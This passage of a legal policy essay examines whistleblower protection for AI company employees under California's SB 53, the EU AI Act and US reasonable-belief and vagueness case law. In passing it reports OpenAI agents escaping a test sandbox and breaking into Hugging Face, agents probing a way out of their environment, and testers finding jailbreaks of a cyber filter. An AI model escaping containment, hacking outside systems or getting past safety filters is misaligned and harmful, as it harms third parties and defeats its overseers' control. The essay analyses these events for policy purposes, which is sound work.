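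OpenAI has two safety frameworks. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is, according to that document, the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53. OpenAI keeps the Preparedness Framework alongside it, partly for practices that go beyond what the law requires. If this arrangement was already in place in February 2026, a breach of the Preparedness Framework would not automatically have breached SB 53, although a false statement about the company's safeguards still might have. OpenAI did not make that argument in the replies Nolan reports, but defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework.

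The two documents differ in how useful they are to an employee. The Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Frontier Governance Framework covers more because it adopts figures close to SB 53's. But its cyber tiers repeat much of the Preparedness Framework's description of High capability without listing the safeguards that each tier requires. Elsewhere OpenAI commits to using "appropriate" mitigations and keeping the remaining risk within "acceptable levels". An employee can check whether the company installed a particular safeguard, but can only give an opinion on whether its safeguards were appropriate, and the company will have recorded its own opinion on that.

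No official finding has settled the dispute. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, alleging public nuisance and a violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither that report nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions SB 53 or GPT-5.3-Codex.

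### The incentive to promise less

A company that must keep its written promises has a reason to make fewer of them, or to word them loosely. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's floor as low because a company only has to adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it, and change it when needed.

A framework can also contain its own exceptions. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. An employee can easily check whether OpenAI acknowledged the change, but would find it much harder to check the effect on overall risk.

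Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how a company can withdraw a promise. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. An employee with evidence in January that work was continuing without adequate safeguards could have pointed to a broken pledge, but by March the policy would have allowed the same conduct if a competitor was close behind.

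KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI developers, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. A company may have a good reason to drop a promise, such as its engineers learning that a safeguard does not work, and withdrawing the promise openly avoids misleading people. But whatever the reason, an employee who relied on the old text loses a ground for reporting.

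SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't require good reasons or safeguards as strong as the old ones. LawAI notes that employees can report a failure to publish a justification as a breach. A false justification could also count as a misleading statement. These rules don't cover a voluntary policy that a company keeps separate from its legal framework, so they apply to a change like Anthropic's only if the changed policy is also the company's framework under SB 53.

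Companies can also change what a framework means without rewriting it. OpenAI's note about autonomy did not change the text of the Preparedness Framework. If the note only explained the text, OpenAI did not have to justify it. But it was arguably a material change if it removed a requirement and the Preparedness Framework was the legal framework. By August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). A new version may determine what OpenAI must do from then on, but a court should judge an earlier breach by the text in force when it happened.

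### Should breaking an internal protocol be enough?

Developers usually don't publish their test plans, release checklists and security procedures, and SB 53 does not make these internal rules binding unless their published framework refers to them. Luskin wants the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover reports that a company broke its internal rules. As drafted, the bill may not protect an employee who knows only that the company ignored its own checklist.

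Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, comment on a draft by the expert group that Newsom appointed after his veto. The draft appeared to suggest that the law should protect reports of a lawful but dangerous practice only if the practice also violated company policy. Bullock and Arnold called this "highly unusual" and warned that it would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. Under such a rule, a developer could dismiss an engineer for reporting that its model helped to make a biological weapon if the developer had no policy on such weapons, but not if it had a strict one.

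The two proposals are compatible, because Bullock and Arnold object to requiring a broken protocol for protection, while Luskin wants a broken protocol to be enough for protection. A statute can protect an employee who reports a serious danger, a violation of law or a breach of a safety protocol, any of which would be enough. An engineer at the developer with no policy would then be protected for reporting the danger, and the GPT-4o testers could be protected for reporting a skipped procedure without having to identify a danger.

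Luskin's proposal would still give companies some incentive to shorten their safety manuals, since every line could support a whistleblower's claim. But a company would gain much less from doing so than under the rule Bullock and Arnold criticised, because its employees could still report dangers and violations of law. The bigger problem is that the proposal would cover trivial breaches of protocol, such as a late signature on a form. Engineers depart from checklists all the time, sometimes for good reasons. A legislature could limit protection to departures that the employee reasonably believes made a safety assessment or a safeguard less reliable. This would bring back some judgement, but far less than asking how likely a catastrophe is.

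Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can raise a concern internally about a possible violation, and the company promises to investigate. Employees may also ask for a summary of a model's test results and the company's safety advisers' recommendations. These promises help employees find evidence, but a promise to investigate does not give them a claim in court if they are dismissed for raising a concern.

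### The European Union's wider definition of a breach

EU law gives more protection to an employee who reports a company for following the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. Article 87 of the EU AI Act applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The 2019 directive defines a breach as an act or omission that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the EU rules it covers. Article 87 has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, an employee of an AI company could use the directive only for a report in a field it already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or personal data.

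The underlying duties are also wider than California's. The AI Act requires companies that supply the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the models' *systemic risks*, which are roughly large-scale risks to, for example, public health, safety and fundamental rights. A risk can qualify without threatening a minimum number of deaths. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which the company also uses to meet European requirements, therefore covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53's list of catastrophic risks leaves out.

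If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arose in Paris today, an employee could accept OpenAI's reading of its framework and still have something to report. The employee could argue that large-scale use of the model without safeguards against misalignment defeated the purpose of the duty to reduce systemic risk. Nobody would have to decide which requirement the words "in conjunction with" applied to. However, a test based on purpose is less certain, because the Act's purposes include supporting innovation as well as protecting health and safety. A manager and an employee may disagree about whether a decision defeats those purposes, much as they would disagree about whether it was dangerous.

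The directive works through the national laws of member states, so it generally protects people who work in the EU, not an engineer in San Francisco. It covers contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members, whom SB 53 does not protect. LawAI thinks this matters around San Francisco, where spouses often both work in AI. Some of the Act's duties have not yet begun, so employees have little to report under them.

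### The violation-based test in Cases A to D

In Case A, the company releases a model that helps with a biological weapon. Whether the release broke the company's framework depends on what the framework promised. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards against misuse before the release of any model that can meaningfully help a novice make a known biological threat. Under that rule, if the company installed no safeguards, the engineer has a clear breach to report. If it installed a filter that testers got past, the company can answer that its safeguards were still sufficient. OpenAI reached that conclusion about cyber misuse of GPT-5.3-Codex. Testers found six jailbreaks for one of its filters that worked on every sample request, but OpenAI decided that its other safeguards were enough to allow the release. The engineer may do better to compare the test results with the company's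 published transparency report. If the company hid or contradicted them in the report, the engineer can report a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

The variant with conventional explosives falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, so lying about those tests probably does not breach that part of the act. The lie could still be a fraudulent business practice. The Associated Press reports in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that Bonta is making a similar argument against OpenAI, whose safety promises he calls deceptive.

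Case B shows how much this test depends on other laws. KQED reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the break-in at Hugging Face, because nobody died or was injured and because the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is doubtful, because the exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and this one measured hacking. If the break-in qualified as deception that increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI arguably had 15 days after discovering it to report it. An employee who learned of the attack on 20 July could not have reported a missed deadline until August.

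The more obvious option is to report the break-in as a violation of hacking law, but the federal statute covers *intentional* access, and OpenAI says it did not know what its agents were doing. Bonta argues in his lawsuit that testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards is itself a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. If the courts agree, an employee in California could report careless testing as a violation of law before anything went wrong, and section 1102.5 would protect some of the same reports as a danger test. OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and no court has yet ruled on the claim.

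The employee who noticed the agents' messages in June is in a weaker position, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers some help. In it, OpenAI commits to reviewing its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. If managers saw the messages and did not review the safeguards, they may have broken that commitment. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) invites anyone with information about similar "incidents or risks" to come forward. But Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a risk only if the risk also points to a violation.

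Company frameworks are of little use in Case C, where a chatbot fosters dependence and delusions. OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework's tracked risks in 2025 and studies the emotional effects of its products separately. Consumer law may apply instead. The Associated Press reports that at least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that its chatbot harms children and encourages paranoia in adults. An employee who reported that the company had deceived users about such effects could also rely on consumer law. California has also passed a law on the safety of companion chatbots for younger users, but it was not yet in effect in October 2026.

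This test helps most in Case D. The GPT-4o testers could not name a danger, and in 2024 breaking a safety commitment did not violate any AI law. Today the Preparedness Framework requires every covered model to undergo a set of automated evaluations before release, and the results must go to the company's safety advisers. If OpenAI skipped those evaluations for a new frontier model, and the commitment formed part of its legal framework, any employee could report the breach without knowing what the tests would have found. If the staff ran every test but had only a week, they would probably have nothing to report, because the framework's testing rules set no minimum time.

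## What an employee must reasonably believe

Most whistleblower laws require only that the employee had a reasonable belief in what they reported. A court can therefore protect an employee who said that GPT-4o needed more testing, or that a jailbroken model would have helped a terrorist, without deciding whether the employee was right. The sceptic assumes that people must first agree on what is unsafe, but the law could protect an honest and competent employee who reported a danger even if experts disagreed about it for years.

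The reasonable-belief test is the best reply to the objection that the law can't define unsafe AI development well enough, and it works well when an employee is mistaken about the facts. It works less well when everyone accepts the facts but disagrees about what counts as a danger, because a tribunal must decide what the belief has to be about before it can judge whether the belief is reasonable.

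### Honest belief and reasonable belief

In *Sylvester v. Parexel International* (2011), the Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals within the U.S. Department of Labor, set out the usual test of reasonable belief for claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The employee must actually have held the belief (the subjective part), and it must be one that a reasonable person with the same training and experience could have held in the same circumstances (the objective part).

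The subjective part of the test requires the employee to sincerely believe the concern, so someone who invents a safety complaint to gain an advantage in a pay dispute fails it. The objective part requires the belief to be reasonable, which excludes a sincere fear of a model based on a rumour.

Employees are compared with people of similar training, so the same mistake may be reasonable for one employee and unreasonable for another. The Review Board cites a court that accepted an employee's reliance on the employer's statements given the employee's limited education, and that suggested holding a legal expert to a higher standard. Most employees who can report a catastrophic danger under SB 53 work on safety, so a court would compare them with other specialists. This helps a biologist who notices something a layperson would miss, but a court would be unlikely to excuse a biologist who overlooks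 an obvious flaw in a test.

Some laws require only *good faith*, meaning an honest belief, whether or not it is reasonable. The Department of Energy's *Matter of Roger W. Hardwick* applies a 1992 rule that protects employees of the department's contractors who disclose what they "in good faith" believe is evidence of fraud or gross mismanagement. Illinois also uses good faith in its test of danger to the public. Under this standard, employees don't have to predict what a tribunal will think reasonable. But the standard also protects sincere reports that have no basis, and an employer contesting one has to attack the employee's honesty.

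### "Definitively and specifically"

Within five years, the Review Board gave the words "reasonably believes" in Sarbanes-Oxley a strict reading and then a generous one.

The Review Board adopted the strict reading in the case of Stacy Platone, who worked for Atlantic Coast Airlines, later renamed FLYi. She had raised concerns about "flight pay loss", payments to pilots that their union reimbursed. An administrative law judge found that she had reasonably believed company officials were involved in a fraud, and in 2004 ordered the airline to give her back pay (Whistleblower Network News, *Fourth Circuit leaves SOX whistleblower out in the cold*). The Board reversed that decision in 2006, holding that a report must relate "definitively and specifically" to the subject of the statute that protects it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2006). A report that the company was materially misstating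 its finances would qualify. In the Board's view, Platone had mentioned only a possible breach of union policy and the airline's difficulty in collecting a debt. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit affirmed the Board's decision in 2008.

So Platone lost because of how she had worded her concern, although the judge who heard the evidence thought her belief reasonable. A similar rule would be hard on AI engineers, who usually report technical facts. An engineer might write that a filter failed on 40% of biology questions without naming a statute or using the word "danger".

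The Administrative Review Board abandoned the rule in *Sylvester*. The employer, Parexel, tested drugs for manufacturers at a hospital in Baltimore. According to the employees' complaints, which the Board accepted as true for the appeal, a nurse named Theresa Neuschafer noticed in March 2006 that four people's charts lacked the times of their cognitive tests. A colleague filled the gaps with the current time. Neuschafer told the study's coordinator, who answered that it was "no big deal", that staff were reporting false data. Kathy Sylvester, a manager responsible for accurate records, reported the same conduct and later complained of false times for blood samples. That summer Parexel dismissed Sylvester for not being "a team player" and Neuschafer because her personality "did not fit in".

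An administrative law judge threw out both claims. He objected that neither woman had mentioned fraud, shareholders or securities to her managers, and he called their allegations speculative "until enforcement action is taken". That is close to a rule that protects employees only if they turn out to be right. In May 2011 the full Review Board reversed him on several points:

- Employees need not explain to the employer why their belief is reasonable.
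- A reasonable belief earns protection even if it is mistaken.
- Employees may report a violation that has not happened yet if they reasonably believe, from facts they know, that it is likely.
- The report need not concern fraud against shareholders, since the act also lists mail, wire and bank fraud.

A rule like the third would have let the employee in Case B report in June that a break-in was likely, without waiting for one to happen, given evidence that the agents were probing a way out of the test environment.

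The Review Board also traced the phrase "definitively and specifically" to nuclear law. The Energy Reorganization Act protects employees who take part in certain listed activities or in "any other action" that carries out the act's purposes. Courts limited that open-ended clause by requiring a definite and specific connection with nuclear safety. The Review Board saw no need for the same limit in Sarbanes-Oxley, which lists the laws it covers. If Congress passes an AI statute that protects reports of danger without describing the danger, judges may add their own limit, and employees will learn what it is only when someone loses a case.

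Employers' lawyers disliked the new reading. The law firm Seyfarth predicted that employees would claim they could justify a complaint later without explaining its basis when they made it. *No longer black and white* (2013), an article on how the decision had fared, found the federal court rulings encouraging for employers, which suggests that some judges still read reports strictly. But an opinion in *Jeffrey Wiest v. Thomas Lynch*, a Third Circuit case, treated the *Platone* rule as superseded and summed up the Review Board's answer to the two Parexel employees as "good enough".

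Even the generous reading has limits. The Administrative Review Board sent the Parexel claims back for further proceedings without deciding that either woman's belief was reasonable. It also distinguished the case of Livingston, an employee who had complained that a drug manufacturer was not properly providing training that the Food and Drug Administration required. The Fourth Circuit had held, without using the words "definitively and specifically", that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect him. An AI employee who complains about poor safety training and relies on Sarbanes-Oxley could fail in the same way.

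A question may not count as a report. In one case in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decisions of the Administrative Review Board* (2011), a truck driver asked whether his company was authorising drivers to break the rules. He lost his case because he had not complained of illegal driving or refused to drive. An engineer who asks "Are we supposed to run this test before launch?" would be wise to add that the company seems to have skipped it.

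### The disinterested observer

For federal government employees, the courts base the objective part of the test on the judgment of an imaginary outsider. This approach comes from a dispute at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, where John White supervised education services. In 1992 he criticised new quality standards for the colleges that taught on the base as too burdensome, and his superiors then moved him to another job.

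The Merit Systems Protection Board accepted that White reasonably believed he was disclosing gross mismanagement because he showed that other employees in similar positions shared his view. In *Lachance v. White*, Chief Judge Mayer (1999) rejected that approach and held that the Board had to ask whether a "disinterested observer" who knew the essential facts "known to and readily ascertainable by the employee" could reasonably reach the same conclusion. Colleagues' agreement might be relevant, but it was not enough. By this reasoning, the thirteen signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter could not have proved that their fears were reasonable just by showing that they shared them.

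The test is more generous than it may look. The observer only has to be *able* to reach the employee's conclusion, so a belief can be reasonable even when there is a reasonable case against it. The observer is also assumed to know only what the employee knew or could easily have found out. When White's case returned to the Federal Circuit, Judge Dyk (2004) confirmed in *White v. Department of the Air Force* that an agency can't make a belief unreasonable by producing information the employee had no reasonable way of obtaining. Reports that appear after the disclosure are also irrelevant, unless they reflect what the employee could have known when making it.

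Suppose a tester warns that a model's filter is weak, but the company has a second study showing that the filter works. The study doesn't affect whether the tester's belief was reasonable if only senior managers have seen it, but it counts against the tester if it has been in a shared folder for a month and the tester didn't look.

### Two researchers and one result

Whether the law protects an employee can depend on the standard of belief, as a hypothetical example shows. A frontier developer tests whether a model helps novices plan the production of a dangerous pathogen. It gives 20 volunteers the model and another 20 only a search engine. Ten people in the first group produce a workable plan, compared with six in the second. The difference is 20 percentage points, but with such small groups the 95% confidence interval runs from about minus 10 to plus 50. The result is consistent with the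 model making no difference or more than doubling a novice's chance of success.

The company's framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow, calls for extra safeguards on any model that gives novices "meaningful" help. The company releases the model without those safeguards. Rosa, who ran the test, thinks the model is dangerous, but Martin, who checked her statistics, thinks the result is noise. A much larger trial a year later will show which of them was right.

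| Who reports the release | Good faith | Reasonable belief | Actual violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa, because she believes the model helps novices | Protected | Probably protected | Protected only if the larger trial proves her right |
| Martin, who doubts the danger but wants to delay the launch for other reasons | Not protected | Not protected | Protected if the larger trial proves Rosa right, whatever he believed |
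| A colleague who believes a rumour and could have read the results but didn't | Protected | Probably not protected | Protected only if the rumour proves true |

If the law required an actual violation, Rosa would have to risk her job without knowing whether she was protected, because the answer would depend on an experiment nobody has run. Under the reasonable belief standard, the later experiment makes no difference, because the court looks at what she knew when she spoke. Martin's disagreement does not defeat her claim either, because a competent researcher could read the existing result as she did, even if another could read it as he did.

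In this example, the reasonable belief standard answers the sceptic's objection fairly well, because neither the employee nor the court needs certainty. But the researchers disagree only about how strongly the model affects novices, which is a question of fact.

### When the standard itself is vague

Now suppose the larger trial has taken place. Without the model, 30% of novices produce a workable plan, and with it 35% do. Rosa and Martin accept these figures, but Rosa thinks an extra five percentage points is "meaningful" because millions of people will use the model, while Martin thinks it is trivial. No further experiment would settle this, because they disagree about what "meaningful" means.

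A tribunal could handle Rosa's claim in two ways. It could decide for itself what "meaningful" requires and then ask whether the facts she knew could meet that standard. If it drew the line at ten points, she would lose, however sensible her reading had seemed. Or it could ask whether a researcher might reasonably have read the word as she did. She would then probably win, and so would almost anyone else with a sincere and arguable reading. The word's vagueness therefore harms employees under the first approach but helps them under the second, where the employer has to allow for every plausible reading.

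Dyk took the first approach to gross mismanagement. White had argued that the Merit Systems Protection Board should ask only whether his belief was reasonable, not whether the Air Force's conduct amounted to gross mismanagement. Dyk saw no difference between the two questions. He wrote that "it is by definition necessary" to apply the standard for gross mismanagement when deciding whether an observer could find it. Requiring only a reasonable belief therefore doesn't help if nobody understands the standard.

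In a footnote, however, Dyk was more lenient toward employees who report a breach of a statute or regulation. They may reasonably believe there was a violation, he wrote, even if that is debatable. The Review Board was similarly lenient toward the Parexel employees. It thought people with their training might reasonably connect false test times with a fraud covered by Sarbanes-Oxley. This approach would help Rosa if she reported a breach of the framework, and it would also help an employee who had read OpenAI's framework as the Midas Project did.

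It is less clear that she would benefit if she reported a danger. In *Chambers*, the Merit Systems Protection Board decided for itself that some of the police chief's warnings were too vague or too speculative. The Board appears to have given the chief latitude about the facts but not about what "substantial and specific" means. A California court could do the same with "material" in SB 53. It could instead ask whether a safety specialist might reasonably have thought the risk material, but no decision so far guarantees that it will.

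Established industries have rules and working practices that make a belief about safety easier to judge. The U.S. Department of Labor describes an example, *Sitts v. Comair*, which the Review Board decided a week after the Parexel case. A pilot reported that a powered system for opening the passenger door had failed. Ground staff could work the door by hand but might be hurt if they did it wrongly. Federal rules allowed the plane to fly with the fault under certain conditions, but the pilot refused to fly it, and Comair dismissed him.

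The Review Board found his belief reasonable despite the airline's assurances. The rules allowed the flight but did not require him to make it, and other rules would lead a pilot to believe that he was responsible for judging whether the aircraft was safe. That responsibility extended to the people helping passengers off the plane. He had also dealt with broken doors like this before.

The ruling should encourage an AI tester whose manager replies that the company's framework permits a release. A permitted release can still be unsafe, and the tester does not have to be persuaded by the manager's reassurance. But the pilot could point to aviation rules that made the decision partly his. An AI tester usually has no equivalent, although professional codes might supply a weaker one. Without such a rule, the tribunal has less to go on when judging whether the tester's belief was reasonable.

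### Danger and policy disagreement

Employees often object to lawful decisions that other sensible people support. Judge Mayer warned that the Whistleblower Protection Act "is not a weapon in arguments over policy". The government later argued that criticism of a lawful policy was protected only if the policy was a gross waste of money. Judge Dyk rejected that argument but set a demanding test for gross mismanagement. The employee must disclose an error so serious that the conclusion that the agency was wrong is "not debatable among reasonable people".

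After more than a decade of litigation, White failed to meet this test. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 colleges, but at least 50 colleges took part in the programme, and some of the 13 objected only to particular requirements. A critical Air Force report from 1995 did not help him either, because its author admitted that experts could reasonably disagree.

If courts applied the "debatable" test to reports of danger, it would defeat almost every warning about advanced AI, because qualified people disagree about nearly all of them. *Chambers* prevents that for federal employees by confining the test to gross mismanagement. Evidence of expert disagreement can therefore defeat a complaint about policy without defeating a report of danger, so each side has an interest in how the tribunal classifies the complaint.

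A tribunal can make that choice quickly. In the Federal Circuit case *Chianelli v. Environmental Protection Agency*, an administrative judge had concluded that an employee's differences with his managers were "solely over the region's environmental policies". The judge relied partly on *Lachance* in finding that the employee had not proved his case.

The decisions do not give a single rule for telling a policy dispute from a report of danger, but one practical test fits them fairly well. The test is whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted the same predictions about what will happen. White's opponents could have agreed that some colleges would leave and still have thought higher standards worth the loss, which makes the disagreement a policy dispute. Chambers predicted particular harms from particular gaps in her patrols, and someone who accepted those predictions would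 have had to accept that people were in danger, even while defending the budget.

On this view, an engineer who says that a company should not race its rivals is disagreeing about policy. The engineer is reporting a danger if the claim is that testers can get past a filter in an afternoon and that the model will then explain how to make a nerve agent. A complaint that two weeks is too short for testing could be either, depending on whether the engineer can say what the tests may miss and who might be hurt. The employee in Case C is reporting a danger, because the company would mainly dispute a factual claim, that the chatbot caused the users' delusions.

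The phrase "failure to appropriately respond" in the AI Whistleblower Protection Act could make this distinction harder to apply. A company could accept that the employee reasonably believed in the danger, then argue that reasonable managers might disagree about the remedy. A court might then apply the "debatable" test in a case about danger, even though the Federal Circuit had excluded it from such cases.

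### SB 53's two standards

California's SB 53 uses both good faith and reasonable belief. The anonymous internal channel must be open to any covered employee who "believes in good faith" that information indicates a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The ban on retaliation covers an employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" the same thing.

LawAI points out that a covered employee may therefore be entitled to use the channel, submit an honest report that turns out to lack reasonable grounds, and have no claim under this part of SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them. Anonymity may not help much. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent a report, especially if only a small group is allowed to use the channel, and SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying.

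In the pathogen test example, Rosa would probably have reasonable cause, so the gap would affect only her colleague who heard the rumour. He could honestly believe the rumour, report it through the channel and receive monthly updates on the investigation, and the company could then dismiss him for making a baseless accusation.

The law should arguably make the internal channel easier to use than a lawsuit. A company loses a few hours to an unfounded internal report, but a well-founded one may prevent a disaster, so the law should encourage staff to speak early. They will do so only if they feel safe using the channel. The legislature could have protected any good-faith report made through it and kept the reasonable cause requirement for reports to the Attorney General, where a mistaken accusation may do more damage.

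Even the lower standard requires the employee to believe in a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk, the same danger described in the ban on retaliation. An engineer who thinks that something odd in the test results deserves a second look may not believe anything so definite. Early suspicions like this are the most useful reports an internal channel could collect.

SB 53 excuses a company's honest and reasonable mistakes, so an employee who wants to report a misleading safety statement needs grounds for believing both that the statement was false and that the company made it dishonestly or unreasonably. Someone who knows the test results, but not who approved the statement or what that person had read, may have evidence only that it was false.

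### What AI employees know about their protection

In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), at least four AI developers answered yes when asked whether their policy explicitly protects people who report "in good faith" or with "reasonable cause to believe", without requiring certainty. Because the question treats the two standards as alternatives, a yes doesn't show which one the company applies. An employee with an honest but poorly supported fear would need to know, because they might be protected only under the good-faith standard.

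AIWI, the whistleblowing group that proposed amendments to the federal bill, developed an anonymous online survey with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover awareness of concerns that staff could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and the channels for disclosing them. AIWI says it will publish a report.

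Respondents may skip any question, including the one about their employer. To screen out impostors, AIWI includes details that only insiders are likely to know and looks for inconsistent answers. These precautions can't make the sample representative, because people who already have a concern may be more willing to answer and the most frightened may stay away. Any percentages will therefore describe the respondents better than they describe the industry.

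*Call on AI companies*, part of a campaign for developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, reports from interviews that many current and former insiders do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One said, "I'm not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures". The campaign group has an interest in this finding, and "many" could mean almost any share of the people it interviewed.

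The notice of rights that SB 53 requires could solve part of the problem by explaining the difference between the standard for using the reporting channel and the standard for protection. If the notice only repeats the act's wording, an engineer will learn where to send a report but may not realise that the act does not protect every honest report.

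## Fair notice and the employer's defences

A manager, like the engineer who reads that notice, has to judge whether a disclosure is protected before any court has read it. Suppose a safety researcher at an AI company has missed deadlines for a year. In March she writes a memo saying that the next model's filters are weak and that people could die because of it. In April her manager wants to dismiss her. If the memo is a protected disclosure and played any part in the decision, the company will need strong proof that it would have dismissed her anyway. If the memo is not protected, the company needs no reason to dismiss her, because she is employed at will.

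Employers can make a strong case that this is unfair. They must predict what a court will later think a specialist could reasonably have believed about a danger that experts cannot measure. Even companies that build safe models face this problem, because the law can protect a mistaken report. Employers also pay safety staff to write warnings, so any of those staff may already have written something that could support a claim. A company that guesses wrong may have to reinstate the worker and pay damages and penalties. Under the amendments that two advocacy groups have proposed to the federal AI bill, a company with $10 billion in worldwide revenue could have to pay up to $100 million for each violation.

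In constitutional terms, this complaint is that the law fails to give *fair notice*, meaning it does not tell people clearly enough what it forbids. Courts will not enforce such a law, which they call "void for vagueness".

### When a law is too vague

Justice Marshall set out the reasons for the requirement in the Supreme Court's *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). Richard Grayned had joined a 1969 demonstration beside a high school in Rockford, Illinois, over the principal's failure to act on Black students' main complaints. He was fined $25 under an ordinance against wilfully making a noise or diversion that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school session, and he argued that the wording was too vague.

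Marshall explained that a vague law can trap innocent people who had no warning. It also leaves policy decisions to police officers, judges and juries, who may apply it arbitrarily. Where a vague law affects speech, people "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than they need to and avoid saying things that are lawful.

He still upheld the ordinance, although he called the question close. He wrote that, "condemned to the use of words," the Court could never expect mathematical certainty from language. The school setting gave the words a measurable meaning, because a noise counted only if it disrupted normal school activity or was about to. The city also had to show that the noise caused the disruption and that the person acted wilfully. A year earlier, the Court had struck down a ban on behaving in an "annoying" manner on the sidewalk, because whether behaviour is annoying depends entirely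 on who is passing.

Retaliation laws share some of the features that saved the Rockford ordinance. The employer must have known about or suspected the report, and the report must have contributed to the dismissal, so a company does not break the law just by dismissing someone who once wrote a memo. But a manager who knows about the memo may still not know that the law protects it.

Courts apply a looser vagueness test to business regulation. The village of Hoffman Estates, Illinois, required shops to have a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". When the owner of a shop called Flipside asked which of his goods this covered, the village attorney advised him to remove everything in one part of the store. He did, and the shop then sued. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, Hoffman Estates* (1982), reasoning that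 economic regulation often has a narrower subject, that businesses can be expected to read the law before they act, and that they may be able to ask officials what a rule means. The Court tolerates more imprecision when penalties are civil and when the law requires intent, but less when a law threatens free speech. Rice, in *Reforming Variable Vagueness*, points out that wording acceptable under the permissive test may fail under the strict one, so the first dispute is often over which test applies.

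A law against retaliation by AI developers regulates businesses that employ lawyers, mostly through civil penalties. It restricts dismissals but not what the company says. The looser test should therefore apply, but employers have two replies. First, the Court accepted that a "quasi-criminal" civil penalty may call for a relatively strict test, and a fine of 1% of worldwide revenue looks much like punishment. Second, Flipside could have asked the village to interpret the ordinance, whereas an AI company can get similar guidance only if some official is willing to say whether a given report counts.

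The doctrine does not protect employees from dismissal by a private company, because it limits only what the government may do to people. An engineer who misjudges the meaning of "substantial and specific danger" can lose her job and have no constitutional grounds to challenge the wording.

### Real risks and imagined ones

An AI company challenging a danger test would probably start with *Johnson v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court (2015) struck down a law because of the way it defined risk. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a felon. The usual maximum was 10 years in prison, but the Armed Career Criminal Act imposed at least 15 if he had three earlier convictions for a serious drug offence or a "violent felony". One clause defined that term to include any felony involving conduct that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another".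 The government counted Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun as a violent felony under this clause.

The Court's precedents required judges to imagine the "ordinary case" of Johnson's crime and decide how risky that was, without considering what he had actually done with the shotgun. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that nobody had a reliable way to do this. In an earlier case on attempted burglary, the majority had imagined a violent encounter with a homeowner, while the dissenters imagined someone shouting from a window and the burglar running away. The clause was also unclear about how much risk was enough. Judges had to infer this from the crimes listed before it (burglary, arson, extortion and the use of explosives), which are not equally dangerous. After four earlier attempts to interpret the clause, the Court struck it down.

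The government objected that dozens of criminal laws use terms such as "substantial risk" and "unreasonable risk". Scalia answered that those laws were safe because almost all of them apply to what a person did on a particular occasion, and in general the Court did not doubt that a law may apply such a standard to "real-world conduct". The Court later struck down two clauses with the same defects. The clause in *United States v. Davis* again concerned crime, and the Court based the vagueness doctrine in that case on the separation of powers as well as due process. The clause in *Sessions v. Dimaya* affected immigration law, according to FindLaw's summary. Deportation is a civil matter, so an employer could cite *Dimaya* to argue that a civil law can fail for the same reason.

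AI danger tests are mostly the kind that Scalia accepted. A court would examine a particular model, the results the employee saw and the safeguards the company had, so it would not have to imagine the ordinary release of an ordinary model. SB 53's list of harmful conduct also differs from the list of crimes in *Johnson* because it only restricts which risks count, so a judge does not have to infer the required level of risk from the examples.

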